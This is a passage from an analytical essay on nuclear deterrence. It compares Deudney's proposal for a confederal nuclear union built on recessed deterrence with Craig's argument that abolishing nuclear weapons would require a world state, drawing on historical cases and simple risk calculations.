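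The record since 1945 fits this case well. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 9 August 1945, and the United States and the Soviet Union never fought each other directly in four decades of rivalry. Burnham wrongly predicted that two nuclear powers would soon go to war. India and Pakistan fought in 1999 and in May 2025, but both times they stopped far short of using nuclear weapons.

Memories of the Second World War and settled borders in Europe may also have helped to keep the peace. Nuclear weapons do not deter every attack. Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in 1973, and Argentina seized the Falkland Islands from Britain in 1982, although Israel and Britain both had nuclear weapons.

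The best one-worldist reply is that fear of nuclear war restrains leaders only because such a war could happen. Deterrence may make nuclear war very rare but cannot make it impossible, so the dispute is about how rare it is.

### What 77 years without nuclear war can show

Two rival states have had nuclear weapons since August 1949, about 77 years ago. Suppose each year has the same independent chance *p* of nuclear war. The chance of 77 years without a nuclear war is then (1 − *p*)⁷⁷, and the chance of at least one in the next century is 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰.

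| Yearly risk | Chance of 77 years without nuclear war | Chance of nuclear war in the next 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93% | 10% |
| 1% | 46% | 63% |
| 2% | 21% | 87% |
| 4% | 4% | 98% |

A constant annual risk of nuclear war of 4 per cent or more is hard to reconcile with the absence of such a war so far. But an annual risk of 1 per cent would have led to no nuclear war nearly half the time, and it would make one more likely than not within a century. The record therefore counts heavily against Burnham, but it does not show whether Waltz or Deudney is right.

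The risk of nuclear war has varied over time. President John F. Kennedy later put the odds of war in the Cuban crisis at between one in three and even. If one in three is right, that crisis alone brings the average risk for the whole period to about 0.4 per cent a year. The risk may also change in the coming decades, since China is building a much larger arsenal and no treaty limits those of the United States and Russia.

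Small yearly risks of nuclear war matter if states keep the weapons indefinitely. The political scientist Joseph Nye defends a policy of "just deterrence". According to *The Myth of Just Nuclear Deterrence* (Rohlfing 2023), Nye bases this policy on a duty to give future generations roughly equal chances of survival. However, even a 0.1 per cent yearly risk of nuclear war adds up to about 10 per cent over each century.

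The yearly risk of nuclear war also determines how much risk is worth taking to replace the present order. Suppose a new order would halve the yearly risk, but the transition carried a one-off chance *t* of nuclear war. If the present risk is 1 per cent a year, the chance of a century without nuclear war is 37 per cent now and would be 61 per cent under the new order. The change is worthwhile if (1 − *t*) × 0.61 is greater than 0.37, which allows a transition risk of up to about 40 per cent. If the present risk is 0.1 per cent a year, the limit is only about 5 per cent. Someone who trusts deterrence as much as Waltz did could therefore reasonably reject even a well-designed replacement.

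## A nuclear union without a world state

Deudney tries to keep the danger of a transition small. Governments would deepen arms control and disarmament step by step, instead of founding a world state and then working out how to control it. The steps would lead to his confederal union, in which nobody holds deployed nuclear weapons and any member can leave.

The union would maintain what Deudney calls whole earth security, a political order that regulates only the most destructive weapons, but at every stage from research to deployment. It would also neutralise areas outside national territory, such as the high seas and orbital space. Britain carries all its nuclear weapons on submarines, so this neutralisation alone would end its present nuclear force.

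Deudney introduced the idea in *Whole Earth Security* (1983), where he argued that the satellites and sensors then making the superpowers' rivalry more dangerous could also support an alternative to it. In 2024, he said that nuclear weapons have made states as fragile as eggs, though realists often picture them as billiard balls. He compared a world state to a bigger billiard ball and his own design to an egg carton, which protects the eggs while keeping them separate.

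### Counting the material

Nuclear weapons need highly enriched uranium or plutonium, both of which give off detectable radiation. Members would fully inventory the world's stock of these materials, stop producing plutonium and enrich less uranium. Independent estimates put the stock at about 1,240 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and more than 500 tonnes of separated plutonium, which as solid metal would take up less than 100 cubic metres. Deudney therefore overstates its bulk when he says that it would roughly fill a school gymnasium.

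A stock this small is easier to guard, but small errors in counting it matter a great deal. In 2012 the US Department of Energy reported a gap of 2.4 tonnes between the plutonium its records showed and the plutonium it could find. Poor early measurements and underestimates of waste probably explain most of the gap. But international inspectors assume that 8 kilograms is enough for a bomb, so 2.4 tonnes would be enough for 300. Inspectors could probably track material well from now on, but they could not be sure that no state had already hidden some.

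Brazil and Argentina show that rivals can inspect each other without a higher authority over them, although neither country had a bomb to give up. Both had secretive enrichment programmes under military rule. Since 1991 a joint agency has sent Brazilian inspectors to Argentine nuclear plants and Argentine inspectors to Brazilian ones.

### Recessed deterrence

The union would also have to decide what to do with the remaining material. It could give a global military guardian a monopoly of it, or dispose of it by burning it in reactors or burying it. Deudney expects the nuclear states to resist both options and prefers recessed deterrence, in which members would dismantle all deployed weapons but keep the capacity to rebuild them at isolated, heavily hardened sites with air and missile defences. Members would have similar sites and would monitor one another's.

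Deudney draws here on the writer Jonathan Schell and the analyst Michael Mazarr. Schell reasoned that nobody can abolish the knowledge of how to build a bomb, so the fear of retaliation would remain after the weapons were gone. An attacker would still expect a nuclear response, but in weeks instead of minutes. A false alarm could no longer start a nuclear war in half an hour, because there would be no weapons to launch.

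Deudney also wants the system to have what engineers call graceful degradation, meaning that it should fail in stages. If the union broke down, its members would slowly return to ordinary deterrence. This is one of the proposal's best features, because it limits the damage if the experiment fails. But a race to rebuild would probably be more dangerous than current deterrence, since governments would be improvising new forces during a crisis.

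Thomas Schelling, one of the founders of deterrence theory, made this objection in 2009. He expected that in a world without nuclear weapons, a dozen or so countries would keep plans to rebuild them at short notice and to attack one another's facilities first, so every serious crisis would become a nuclear crisis.

South Asia in the 1990s offers some evidence for both sides. By about 1990, India and Pakistan could probably each assemble nuclear weapons, but neither openly deployed any, and neither attacked the other's nuclear sites. India tested weapons on 11 May 1998, and Pakistan followed 17 days later. Pakistan could respond quickly without a declared arsenal, as the theory requires, but the likelihood of a response did not stop India from testing.

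Deudney does not make clear which members would have the rebuilding sites. If every member had them, scores of countries would gain the capacity to build nuclear weapons. If only the present nuclear states had them, the union would preserve the inequality that many other countries resent in the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

### A timing example

Suppose, with invented numbers, that every member needs 12 weeks to rebuild a weapon and that the others detect cheating after 3 weeks. A cheater that starts at week 0 has a weapon at week 12. The others detect the cheating at week 3, which gives them 9 weeks' warning. If they start rebuilding at once, they finish at week 15, so the cheater is the only armed state for 3 weeks.

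The table shows what happens when one assumption changes.

| Assumption | Cheater armed | Others armed | Warning | Time exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic example | Week 12 | Week 15 | 9 weeks | 3 weeks |
| Everyone needs 52 weeks to rebuild | Week 52 | Week 55 | 49 weeks | 3 weeks |
| Others detect cheating after 1 week | Week 12 | Week 13 | 11 weeks | 1 week |
| Others take 4 weeks to agree to rebuild | Week 12 | Week 19 | 9 weeks | 7 weeks |
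| Cheater has secretly prepared to rebuild in 8 weeks | Week 8 | Week 15 | 5 weeks | 7 weeks |

When all states rebuild at the same speed, a cheater's victims are exposed for as long as they take to detect the cheating and decide to rebuild. Deudney's "longer fuse" therefore gives more warning but does not shorten the exposure. Only faster detection, faster decisions or a head start for the victims can do that.

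The design therefore depends on hardened sites surviving those 3 weeks, or on members stopping the cheater during the 9 weeks before it has a weapon. Suppose the cheater finishes two weapons at week 12 and two more each week after that, for a total of eight by week 15. If it needs two to destroy a hardened site, it can destroy at most four sites. Eight other members with three sites each would still have at least 20 of their 24, but a single rival could lose all three of its sites.

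That rival would have to trust other members to retaliate on its behalf. Charles de Gaulle built French nuclear weapons partly because he doubted that the United States would risk its own cities for Paris, and members of a nuclear union would have similar doubts. The cheater might also use its first weapon to demand that the others stop rebuilding. A member with a strong air force could act even earlier by bombing a rival's sites with conventional weapons, which is why Deudney wants the sites so heavily defended.

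The members could impose sanctions within nine weeks, but they may need longer to start a war. After Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990, the United Nations imposed sanctions within four days, while an unusually united coalition took 24 weeks to begin its attack. An air strike on a few buildings would need much less preparation, but governments would first have to agree that the evidence of cheating was good enough. The surviving sites are therefore a more reliable safeguard than action by the members, if the workers who would rebuild the weapons also survive.

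### Tests and open laboratories

Deudney also wants to slow the invention of new weapons. He fears that new technology will make each arms control agreement obsolete almost as soon as governments have negotiated it. Test bans help because a state is unlikely to rely on a complicated new weapon it has never tested. He wants all states to publish their test results or, better still, to conduct all tests jointly.

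The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests has never entered into force, but its monitoring network detected all six of North Korea's tests between 2006 and 2017. However, a test ban would do less to stop a state from rebuilding an old design. The United States had never tested the type of bomb it dropped on Hiroshima.

To catch weapons at an earlier stage, Deudney revives a proposal by the physicist Niels Bohr, who urged the United Nations in June 1950 to work for an open world in which states shared scientific knowledge. Much basic science is still open, and Deudney hopes that members could gradually extend this openness to weapons laboratories, though he admits that this would be a radical change. One risk is that inspectors who learn enough to recognise secret weapons work may also learn how to do it.

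Controlling missiles may be easier. Deudney points out that Cold War agreements mostly limited the vehicles that carry nuclear weapons, and he thinks a ban on all ballistic missiles deserves more attention. Satellites can detect missile flight tests, and a rebuilt warhead carried by aircraft would take hours to arrive rather than the half hour a missile takes.

### Who decides and who punishes

Several officials would have to agree before a member used nuclear weapons. Since 2016, two members of the US Congress, Ted Lieu and Edward Markey, have repeatedly proposed requiring a congressional declaration of war before a president can launch a nuclear first strike. Defenders of the president's sole authority argue that a missile attack leaves no time to consult anyone. Recessed deterrence would mostly remove this objection, because a legislature can meet many times in 12 weeks. According to Deudney's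 interviewer in 2016, *Bounding Power* also includes the idea that a global agency might hold part of the launch codes.

As the timing example shows, these checks put a member that obeys them at a disadvantage, because it needs time to authorise rebuilding while a cheater has already ignored them. Four weeks of debate would more than double the time that member is exposed. Members could reduce the problem by letting several officials authorise rebuilding quickly and requiring wider consent before anyone used a weapon.

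Palau, in the western Pacific, shows how the constitutional limits Deudney recommends might work. Its 1981 constitution banned nuclear weapons unless three-quarters of voters approved them. The United States wanted access for its nuclear-armed ships, but for years an agreement allowing this failed to win the required majority. In 1992 Palauan voters amended the constitution so that a simple majority was enough, and the agreement took effect in 1994. The limit lasted for more than a decade against a superpower's wishes, but a determined government eventually found a legal way around it.

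The greatest tension in the proposal concerns criminal law. Deudney wants no general enforcer, but he does want uniform standards of policing and courts that could try national leaders. A union whose courts can try individuals is a federation in criminal law, even if Deudney calls it confederal. Somebody would have to set the policing standards and resolve disagreements between national courts and the union's.

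Craig argues that the need to stop secret rearmament would push the union further towards hierarchy. Nuclear weapons are small and easy to hide, and one hidden arsenal could threaten the whole arrangement, so he doubts that the union could avoid acquiring substantial state powers. Deudney's best answer is that recessed deterrence makes perfect policing less necessary, because a few hidden bombs are much less useful if other members can rebuild theirs. Craig quotes him as hoping for a regime so important that "all states, even the most capable, depend on it" for their security.

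Under the European arrest warrant, in use since 2004, national police in the European Union arrest suspects at the request of other members' courts. The union has no police force of its own that could seize a president, so this is not hierarchy in Deudney's sense. But the system depends on judges trusting one another, and they sometimes refuse a request when they doubt the suspect will get a fair trial. American and Chinese judges would have far more reason to refuse each other's requests.

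The largest nuclear powers are also moving away from this part of the plan. The presidents of the United States, China and Russia met in Shenzhen in November 2026 and warned the International Criminal Court against exceeding its authority, according to Open Magazine's *‘A nuclear war cannot be won’* (2026). Deudney's courts would need far more authority over those three governments than that court has. Without that authority, the union would have to rely on national courts, which would restrain leaders much more in some members than in others.

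### Education and ceremony

Deudney thinks people forget about nuclear danger because they never see the weapons. Members would therefore teach the same facts about nuclear war in their schools, and their leaders would swear oaths to the union's constitution and meet regularly to renew them. He also suggests that members might occasionally explode a nuclear weapon in a remote place, with the responsible officials sitting as close as they safely could.

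That last idea conflicts with the rest of the plan. Someone would have to assemble a weapon, and an explosion in the open air would spread fallout and break the 1963 treaty banning such tests. The general idea is more sensible. In October 1983 Reagan watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, and wrote in his diary that it had left him greatly depressed. It is hard to know how much the film affected his policy. School lessons would probably affect leaders less than voters.

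Education can begin without the nuclear states' permission. Deudney suggests that countries supporting the treaty banning nuclear weapons could start these lessons and ceremonies themselves, then press the nuclear states to join.

### The right to leave

A right to leave would help the union avoid a war over secession like the American Civil War, but it also means the union cannot promise permanent safety from nuclear weapons.

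Leaving openly would be less dangerous than cheating. In the timing example, the other members learn of a departure the day it is announced. If they start rebuilding at the same time as the departing member, everyone finishes in week 12 and nobody is exposed. A rule that kept inspectors in place during a six-month notice period would give members about 38 weeks before the first weapon was ready. A government that felt threatened might also prefer a legal exit to a secret programme.

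The larger danger is that one departure would lead to others. If China left, India would probably want to rebuild its weapons, and Pakistan would then want to do the same. If there were even a 1 per cent chance each year that a departure would break up the union, the union would be unlikely to last a century.

A breakup would not itself be a war, and members would have time to negotiate a new agreement. Deudney's union is therefore better understood as slowing the return of nuclear danger than as ending it. A ban on leaving would make the union permanent only if someone could enforce it against a state able to rebuild nuclear weapons.

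### The end of the Cold War as evidence

Deudney's main evidence that governments might accept such restraints comes from the diplomacy of Mikhail Gorbachev and Ronald Reagan. In January 1986 Gorbachev proposed eliminating all nuclear weapons by 2000. He also wanted the United Nations to do much more to settle conflicts. Deudney credits part of this thinking to Soviet scientists such as Evgeny Velikhov, Gorbachev's science adviser, who had discussed arms control with Western physicists at the Pugwash conferences. Reagan was a hard-line anti-communist, but he had been active in the Los Angeles peace movement of the late 1940s and intensely disliked nuclear weapons.

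Reagan and Gorbachev met at Reykjavik in October 1986 and came close to agreeing to abolish nuclear weapons. The talks failed because Reagan refused to confine his missile defence programme to the laboratory. The next year they signed a treaty that eliminated their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed 2,692 missiles. American inspectors lived outside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia for 13 years, while Russian inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

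This is good evidence that bitter rivals can accept intrusive inspections without a government above them, but weaker evidence that one-worldist ideas caused the change. The political scientists Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth argued in 2000 that economic decline had made it too costly for the Soviet Union to go on competing. Deudney concedes that scholars still disagree about why the Cold War ended. Economic decline explains well why Gorbachev wanted to reduce the rivalry, but less well why he wanted to abolish nuclear weapons, since conventional forces cost far more.

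The episode also depended heavily on two unusual leaders. The treaties left both countries with thousands of nuclear weapons, so neither had to trust the other with its survival. Members of Deudney's union would have to trust each other that much once they had dismantled their last ready weapons.

Ukraine's experience will make other governments cautious about giving up nuclear weapons. Ukraine inherited about 1,900 long-range warheads from the Soviet Union, though Moscow kept control of the launch codes. By 1996 it had sent them all to Russia. In return, Russia, Britain and the United States promised to respect its borders. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022. A recessed deterrent would at least let a state rebuild its weapons after such a betrayal, but a state that needed weeks to do so might be too late, since Russian tanks reached the outskirts of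 Kyiv within days.

### The unravelling

Most of the agreements that limited American and Russian nuclear forces have now ended.

| Treaty | What it limited | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Defences against long-range missiles | The United States left in 2002 |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, 1987 | Ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | The United States left in 2019, after accusing Russia of cheating |
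| New START, 2010 | Long-range forces, with 1,550 deployed warheads on each side | Russia suspended it in 2023, and it expired in February 2026 |

Deudney rejects the view that arms control failed, arguing that the agreements reduced the danger but states failed to maintain them. He puts much of the blame on the United States, which left several major treaties while improving its own weapons. This is fair to the treaties, but it does not help his proposal much, because a union that members can leave would also depend on these governments to maintain it.

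When New START expired, Lewis and Stein (2026, *(Just Like) New START is Over*) discussed a reported informal deal to avoid drastic steps for six months while the two sides talked. Little came of the deal. In August the Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026, *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*) reported that Moscow had offered to keep the treaty's main limits, but Washington wanted a better agreement that included China. There was no dialogue at that point, and Russia saw no sense in making new proposals. In late September the Kremlin's spokesman said talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*).

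The Shenzhen summit on 19 November produced a small advance. Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2026) reported for Reuters in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* that the three presidents promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. They also repeated Reagan and Gorbachev's 1985 statement that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. China's participation matters because it had long resisted formal nuclear talks, since its arsenal is much smaller than the other two. But the leaders set no timetable and promised no reductions, and Putin said the declaration would not force countries to comply (Reuters, 2026).

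The world had an estimated 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026, according to *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) by SIPRI, a research institute in Stockholm.

| Warheads, January 2026 | Estimated number |
|---|---|
| Total | 12,187 |
| In military stockpiles for potential use | 9,745 |
| Deployed on missiles or with aircraft | 4,012 |
| Deployed on ballistic missiles at high alert | 2,100–2,200 |

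Almost 60 per cent of the warheads in military stockpiles are in storage, which is a small step towards recessed deterrence, though they are still assembled weapons. But AFP's *World facing increased nuclear risk, researchers warn* (2026) reports that nuclear states are taking warheads out of storage and putting them on delivery systems. China and India, which traditionally kept their warheads apart from their missiles, may now sometimes mount a few warheads in peacetime. SIPRI also expects the total number of warheads to start rising in the coming years, because states are dismantling old ones more slowly and deploying new ones faster.

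Deudney once hoped that the use of a nuclear weapon would shock governments into changing the world order. By 2016 he was less confident and thought it might lead to a long period of further arms racing and more nuclear attacks.

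## The objection that mutual restraint needs a world state

Campbell Craig agrees with Deudney that nuclear weapons and anarchy cannot safely coexist, but he thinks mutual restraint is too weak a remedy. The two published opposing essays in a 2019 special issue that Beardsworth and colleagues edited. Craig argues that any regime able to end nuclear danger would have to become a Weberian world state, with a monopoly on war-making weapons. He also argues that the liberal union Deudney has in mind would amount to a Pax Americana, a peace that the United States imposes and controls.

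### Craig's argument

The first charge runs roughly as follows:

1. A few nuclear weapons can decide a war, and they are small and easy to hide.
2. No state will give up its last weapons unless it is almost certain that every other state has done the same and cannot rearm.
3. Only an authority with a monopoly of war-making weapons can provide that certainty.
4. A regime that ends nuclear danger must therefore become a Weberian world state.

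Craig explains the second premise in an essay on disarmament. Some nuclear states might disarm, but he expects the process to stop when two or three are left, because a state that destroyed its last weapon would be at the mercy of any rival that had secretly kept a few. He asks Western supporters of disarmament whether they would want a President Bernie Sanders to give up the last American bomb if the only other nuclear power were an autocratic Russia with designs on Europe. Craig thinks governments can foresee this problem, so the last few nuclear states would probably not even start disarming.

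Opponents of disarmament use similar reasoning. Elbridge Colby, an American strategist who became the Pentagon's policy chief in 2025, found abolition unappealing because it seemed to require a world government, according to Acton and Perkovich (2009). Someone who accepts Craig's premises but fears a world state more than nuclear war can therefore conclude that states should keep their weapons.

### The plans of 1946

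Craig's main evidence is the failure of the first attempt to put atomic energy under international control. In January 1946 the American secretary of state appointed a committee under the diplomat Dean Acheson. Its consultants, led by the public administrator David Lilienthal, included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. The consultants thought inspectors could never keep up with rival national programmes, so they proposed an international authority that would control the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant itself.

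The authority would spread these plants among many countries. If a government seized the plants on its territory, other countries would notice and would have similar plants on theirs. The United States would hand over its knowledge and facilities in stages. The consultants did not say how to punish a violator. Their plan gave the plants an international owner, which Deudney's union lacks, but it relied on early warning and a balance of facilities, much as recessed deterrence does.

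President Harry Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations. Like Hamilton, Baruch thought a law was worthless without a penalty. On 14 June 1946 he proposed swift punishment for violators, and said no permanent member of the Security Council should be able to veto it. The United States would dispose of its bombs only after the control system was working.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would ban atomic weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months, and within six months each would pass laws to punish violators. He offered no international inspection at that point. Gromyko's plan resembles Deudney's idea of parallel domestic limits. It shows that such limits are worth little on their own, because the Americans would have had to trust Soviet courts to restrain Stalin.

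Craig explains both refusals by the fear of being cheated or dominated. Washington would not risk giving up the bomb while the Soviet Union secretly built one, and the American Joint Chiefs of Staff thought even a 99 per cent guarantee was too weak. Stalin expected Americans and their allies to supply most of the inspectors and any army sent to punish a violator. He also had his own atomic project, and under the Baruch Plan the Soviet Union could not have vetoed punishment for it. On 30 December, five days after the first Soviet reactor started up in Moscow, the UN Atomic Energy Commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining.

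Other historians mostly support this account. Barton Bernstein concluded in 1974 that neither government was prepared to take the risks the other required. David Holloway argued in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that Stalin would have wanted his own bomb even if the Americans had been more open with him during the war.

Craig gets the sequence of events wrong. He dates the Acheson-Lilienthal report to January and writes that revelations of Soviet spying, which became public in February, helped persuade Truman not to go ahead with it. But the consultants finished the report in March, and Truman had known about a Soviet spy ring since the previous autumn. The spy scandal therefore explains Truman's decision less well than Craig suggests, though the fear of Soviet cheating was real.

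The episode is good evidence that the two countries distrusted each other, but it does little to show that mutual restraint needs a world state. Craig writes that neither country would have disarmed permanently under anything less than an authoritative world government. Yet neither showed any interest in joining one. The proposal to abolish the veto, which came closest to creating a higher authority, made the plan even harder for Stalin to accept. Conditions in 1946 were also unusually bad for an agreement, since one side had the bomb, the other was racing to build it, and there were no satellites to photograph Soviet territory. By 1988, Soviet leaders were allowing American inspectors to live outside a missile factory.

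### Morgenthau and the contest for power

Hans Morgenthau reached Craig's conclusion much earlier. In 1957 he told a US Senate subcommittee that effective general disarmament was "tantamount to the establishment of a world government". By about 1960 he had decided that only a world state with a monopoly on the most destructive weapons could reliably prevent nuclear war.

He did not campaign for a world state because he thought arms races reflect a deeper competition for power, which rivals must settle before they can disarm. During the Cold War, he saw only two ways to reach a single authority quickly. The United States could disarm alone and leave the world to the Soviet Union, or the West could conquer the Soviet Union. He rejected both and recommended negotiation, limited arms control and patience.

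A Carnegie Endowment report by Perkovich and Yoshida (2025) opens with a quotation that reverses cause and effect, describing two governments for which acquiring more weapons "generated conflict rather than merely reflecting it". The end of the Cold War gives some support to both views. The 1987 missile treaty came before the United States and the Soviet Union had settled their rivalry, and probably helped them settle it. The deepest cuts came afterwards, as Morgenthau would have expected. But both countries kept thousands of warheads even when relations were at their best, so ending a rivalry is evidently not enough to make states disarm.

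Craig and Deudney disagree about what held Morgenthau back. Deudney suggests that he feared tyranny and could only imagine a world order that looked like a nation-state. Craig replies that Morgenthau called a world state a potential "totalitarian monster" in 1947, before the hydrogen bomb changed his views. But Craig also quotes him asking in 1960 how institutions could take control of atomic power without submerging nations in "a universal tyranny". So Morgenthau still feared tyranny after accepting the need for a world state, though Craig is probably right that this fear was not decisive.

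### Would the United States be in charge?

The Pax Americana charge rests partly on a 2012 paper by Deudney and Ikenberry for the Council on Foreign Relations. They wanted the United States to use its power to promote democracy and strengthen international institutions, and hoped for the "worldwide triumph of the liberal vision". Craig argues that only the United States could build and police a liberal order on this scale, so Russia and China would refuse to join. The union would then have to stay armed against them, which is more or less the situation today.

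Craig sees two ways for Deudney to escape this problem. The first is to wait for Russia and China to become liberal, but that might never happen, and waiting makes little sense when the danger is urgent. The second is for the United States to seek enough nuclear superiority to force them to join. This would risk nuclear war, and success would produce an American world state, the kind of hierarchy Deudney wants to avoid.

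This is a fair criticism of the 2012 paper, but it applies less to the nuclear union. Deudney's 2024 proposal gives the United States no special role, and in a 2016 interview he said the country had gone from leading the reform of world order to being "its major obstacle". Craig's description of the United States as a "liberal hyperpower bestriding the world" is also dated, since China has grown stronger and the United States has left several arms treaties. A union today might fail because no powerful state wants to lead it.

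Craig's question about who would really run the inspections is still a good one. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons has 193 members, including the United States, Russia and China, so illiberal powers will evidently join an intrusive disarmament regime. The same rules formally apply to all members, but that does not guarantee them equal influence over the people who apply the rules. In 2002, the United States campaigned to remove the organisation's director-general, José Bustani, and won a majority of the votes cast for or against.

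### Must the members be liberal?

Deudney's writings differ on how much mutual restraint depends on the kind of state involved. In the 1999 article on co-binding, he and Ikenberry thought that mutual restraint suited liberal states best. Montesquieu had similarly wanted the members of a union to resemble one another. In "Going Critical", which Lewis-Jones quotes, Deudney argues that all states, whatever their ideology, have a primary interest in physical survival. He therefore thinks they are far more likely to accept verifiable reductions than to give a central body "decisive military power".

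An illiberal government can meet some of the nuclear union's requirements, such as declaring its uranium, dismantling warheads and admitting inspectors. But the union also requires limits on each member's own leaders, and those limits depend on independent courts.

If Russia and China joined as they are now, the union would have inspections but few reliable domestic restraints. It would be closer to a very strong arms control treaty than to the negarchy Deudney describes. It would still be useful, but its members would have to rely more on being able to rebuild their own weapons.

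### Wendt's inevitable world state

Alexander Wendt thinks a world state will come whether or not anyone sets out to build it. In *Why a World State Is Inevitable* (2003), he describes two pressures that work together. Weapons become more destructive, which makes anarchy more dangerous. People and states also want others to recognise them as equals, and they resist those who refuse. As weapons spread, ignoring this resistance harms even powerful states.

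Wendt expects the world to pass through five stages:

1. A system of states with few shared rules.
2. A society of states that accept one another's right to exist.
3. A world society whose members settle their disputes without war.
4. Collective security, in which all members defend any one that is attacked.
5. A world state.

Wendt guessed that the process of forming a world state would take another one or two centuries. A union based on mutual restraint would belong around the third or fourth stage. He considers these stages unstable because a great power could still use force on its own. *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* explains that weaker societies would not trust a loose system to protect them from such a power, so they would keep pressing for something stronger.

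Wendt's world state would be loose enough to leave culture and most politics to its members, and it could even use national armies if a common authority could command them. The main difference from Deudney's union is that members would have to obey common decisions about force and could not leave.

Wendt's claim that a world state is inevitable is difficult to defend. He cited an estimate that the world had about 600,000 independent political communities in 1000 BC, compared with about 200 today. But United Nations membership has grown from 51 in 1945 to 193 now, mainly because empires broke up. The desire for recognition that is supposed to produce a world state led many peoples in those empires to demand states of their own. A large nuclear war could also end the process before a world state formed. Vaughn Shannon objected in 2005 that calling a world state inevitable distracts attention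 from the choices that might make one possible.

A union might stop short of becoming a state partly because, as Deudney argues, nuclear weapons block conquest. If members could rebuild nuclear weapons, none could safely force the others into a tighter union as Prussia did in Germany. States also used to form when groups united against an outside enemy, but humanity as a whole has no such enemy.

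The same reasoning suggests that the union would be fragile. If neither conquest nor an outside enemy pushes members together, they may drift apart. Mutual restraint could therefore last without turning into a world state, but only while the union's most powerful members kept choosing it.

### A government without foreign enemies

Deudney first replies to Craig that a world government would not need to resemble a state, because it would have no outside enemies. In "Going Critical", he writes that a completed arms control regime would take the world out of anarchy but that it "does not entail the erection of a world state".

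He is right that a world government would lose the most common excuse for a large army, but governments also build repressive institutions to fight enemies at home. Myanmar's army has fought mainly domestic rebels since independence in 1948 and has ruled the country for much of that time. A world body searching for hidden nuclear weapons would have a similar reason to demand secrecy, informers and emergency powers. Its agents might have a better excuse than most secret police, since one hidden arsenal could kill millions.

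Deudney's second reply is that avoiding a monopoly on nuclear weapons is better than creating one and then trying to control it. If one body held all the world's nuclear weapons, nobody outside it could resist on equal terms, and everyone would depend on its own officers to disobey unlawful orders.

Craig accepts that an inescapable tyranny is a serious danger. He would rather look for ways to prevent it than rely on an alternative that he thinks cannot work, but he offers no design of his own. His disarmament essay makes the idea of a world state less alarming by suggesting that it might not need to keep nuclear weapons, just as Britain does not need battleships to police its own streets. A world state would still have to be able to overpower any national army that tried to rearm.

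Cheneval proposes a supranational body that would govern only nuclear weapons. He admits that this would create new risks but considers it the best long-term choice. The narrow mandate would give world officials fewer reasons to interfere in ordinary life. Early advocates of a minimal world state had the same hope, however, and Burnham's warning about whoever controls atomic weapons applies to both proposals.

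The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* describes a debate among republicans about whether a world state would fulfil or destroy the conditions for non-domination, which means living without a master who can interfere with you at will. A world state could free weak countries from the power of strong ones, but it could also become a master over them all. William Scheuerman, a political theorist who has written sympathetically about Morgenthau, is closer to Craig's view. His *Cosmopolitanism and the World State* (2014) argues that many supporters of strong global rules dismiss a world state too quickly, and that such rules would probably need some of a state's powers behind them.

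### Existential security

Lewis-Jones points out that neither Craig nor Deudney explains why governments that recognise the danger of nuclear war have done so little to change the system. He approaches the question through existential security, the protection of humanity and advanced civilisation as a whole, whereas national security protects one state, often by threatening others. He thinks relying on nuclear deterrence is incompatible with existential security because it risks everyone's survival.

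He argues that this is because states also want what he calls ontological security, a stable sense of who they are. Nuclear weapons and familiar rivalries can become part of a country's identity, so disarmament feels like a loss even when it would make people safer. He cites NATO's declaration that it will remain a nuclear alliance as long as nuclear weapons exist.

Identity probably matters in countries such as France, where many people associate nuclear weapons with national independence. But a government that only feared its rivals would behave in much the same way, so it is hard to know how much identity affects the decision to keep them. South Africa gave up its nuclear weapons around 1990, as its foreign wars and apartheid were ending, so either a reduced threat or a change in identity could explain its decision.

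Lewis-Jones wants the great powers to build a system of common security, in which each accepts the others' right to survive and keep their positions. Liberal and illiberal states could both belong to it. This avoids the Pax Americana problem, but only by assuming much of the goodwill that is now missing. He acknowledges that existential security will not succeed unless governments see it as part of their own national security.

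Lewis-Jones also uses a different standard of success from Craig's. He thinks deep arms control could provide existential security if it removed the danger of a nuclear winter that destroys civilisation. That might be possible even if a few weapons, or the ability to rebuild them, remained. Craig would object that even a small nuclear war could kill millions, and that arsenals could grow again.

### What better verification could change

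Craig's first premise is partly about technology. South Africa built six nuclear bombs in secret and dismantled them before its president told the world in 1993, which shows that finished weapons can be easy to hide. Thin lead shielding can also block much of the radiation from highly enriched uranium. Producing the uranium is harder to hide, and inspectors who later examined South Africa's plants and records found no sign that any was missing. Better monitoring could make new secret arsenals much less likely, but a country that refused to cooperate might still be able to hide a few old warheads.

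The second premise depends on how much certainty a state needs. The world has nine nuclear states, so each would have to worry about eight others. Suppose a state is 99 per cent sure that each of the others has disarmed, and that the risks are independent. The chance that all eight have disarmed is 0.99⁸, or about 92 per cent, which leaves almost an 8 per cent chance that at least one has cheated. If the state is 99.9 per cent sure of each, the chance of at least one cheat falls to 0.8 per cent. Better verification would therefore help, although the Joint Chiefs would probably not have accepted even a 0.8 per cent risk.

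How much certainty is enough also depends on what a cheater could do with its weapons. Governments banned chemical weapons without creating a world state, and by July 2023 they had destroyed all their declared stocks. Syria joined the ban in 2013 but kept part of its programme and used nerve gas again. The attacks were terrible for Syrians but did not give their government power over other countries. Craig replies that a few thermonuclear missiles would give a cheating state that power.

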